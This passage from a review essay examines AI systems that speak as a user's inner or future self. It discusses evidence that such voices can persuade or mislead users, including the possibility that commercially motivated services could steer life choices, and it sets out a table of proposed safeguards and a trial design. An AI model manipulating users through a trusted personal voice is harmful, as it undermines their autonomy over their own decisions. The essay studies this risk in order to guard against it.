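A voice that speaks as part of Ana can mislead her about herself as well as about narrowboats. The best evidence that this could matter comes from the fifth group in the future-self experiment, where 8 of 40 people adopted a future that the system had generated. They may have recognised a good idea, and they may also have trusted it more because it came in their own voice, from their own face, with memories of a happy life. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test a stranger making the same suggestion, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed. They warn that a careers service with commercial partners could make some futures more vivid than others, and that its users would find this hard to detect.

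In *Future You*, people who found the conversation more persuasive also reported larger gains in future self-continuity, with a correlation of 0.39. Making the older self more compelling may therefore increase both its benefit and its power to mislead. Albrecht and colleagues worry that authorship of a person's life story could shift from the user to the algorithm.

Rumination means going over the same distress repeatedly without getting closer to a solution. An anxious voice that must always return to its worry could encourage it, as InnerPond's circling voices suggest. This is a concern, but it doesn't prove harm, because the effect of a tiring conversation may end when the user closes the window. The future-self experiments leave the question open because Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not examine distress, unrealistic expectations or confusion about identity. Talking to a contented older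 self for a few minutes would also reveal little about the effects of talking to a frightened one for weeks.

These systems collect sensitive records, whatever effect they have on the user. *Future You* collected a photograph, a voice recording and answers about low points, turning points and important relationships. A system of inner voices would also record the doubts and half-made decisions that people tell nobody. A participant in Hong, Kuo and colleagues' study compared such thinking to the mistaken working behind a maths solution, which you leave out when you show someone the answer.

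In an inner dialogue, unlike an ordinary diary, a model writes much of the first-person text. If the Traveller says "I never wanted that flat", someone who reads the log later could take this for Ana's own confession. The program should keep the speaker's name on every line it exports, and let Ana delete a voice together with everything it said.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have proposed more safeguards than they have tested. The table lists the proposals from two of these teams alongside the closest evidence from the studies described here.

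| Safeguard | Proposed by | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show a self for each option, not just one | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | People who met two selves moved in both directions, but changed more often than controls |
| Say that each self is a possibility, not a prediction | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | None |
| Let users correct or regenerate a self | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | InnerPond users edited their voices, but there was no comparison group |
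| Present selves as partners in reflection, not advisers | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | None |
| Show whether agents share sources or memory | Lee and Lee | None |
| Require outside evidence before an agent changes its view | Lee and Lee | None |
| Add a pause when agents converge or confidence rises quickly | Lee and Lee | None |

Neither team tested its proposed safeguards by comparing the same system with and without them. Showing users both selves came closest to such a test, and the result illustrates why testing matters. It balanced the direction of the influence but did not make it small, and two equally rosy futures can still give users a false picture of both choices.

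Keeping at least one dissenting voice has somewhat better support. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were less likely to abandon a correct answer when one adviser disagreed with the others. But when five advisers split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy, so more disagreement isn't always better. A dissenter also needs a real objection, or Ana will learn to ignore it. Ghosh and colleagues call this persona fatigue, and note that nobody knows how quickly it sets in.

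Reassuring words need testing too. Song and colleagues suggest that agents tell users it is fine to disagree, as a way to keep them from resisting persuasion. In Ana's system, the same sentence might protect her independence or make her easier to persuade.

### A trial that would isolate the effect of several voices

To find out whether plurality helps, a researcher would have to give everyone the same time and the same material. Suppose a model first writes a list of points about each participant's decision, using what they have said about themselves. The researcher then assigns people at random to one of four half-hour sessions:

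- they read the points and write about them alone;
- one agent discusses all the points with them;
- two agents divide the points and talk to them one after the other;
- the same two agents also discuss the points with each other.

The single agent should know as much about the person as the two agents do, and all of them should speak either as "I" or as "you". Otherwise the comparison would mix the number of voices with how personal they sound. For any outcome, let $w$, $o$, $s$ and $d$ be the average results of the four groups, in that order. Then

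$$o - w = \text{talking to an agent}, \qquad s - o = \text{plurality}, \qquad d - s = \text{dialogue between voices}$$

The future-self experiment compared talking against a much shorter and looser version of the first session, and none of its groups heard selves talk to each other. Song and colleagues tested the effect of having several agents alone by keeping the arguments fixed, but their agents all took the same side, and the topics were public issues.

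The trial would also have to be much larger. If 20% of people changed their choice after talking to one agent and 30% after talking to two, a study would need about 290 people per group, or nearly 1,200 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had about 38 per group.

A change of choice should not be the main result, because a harmful push could then count as a success. The researcher could ask people after six months whether they had acted on their decision and whether they were glad of it. To check for rumination, the researcher could use short weekly questionnaires about how often people had gone over the decision without getting anywhere. Some participants could return for several sessions, so that the researcher could see whether they still listened to their voices by the fifth.
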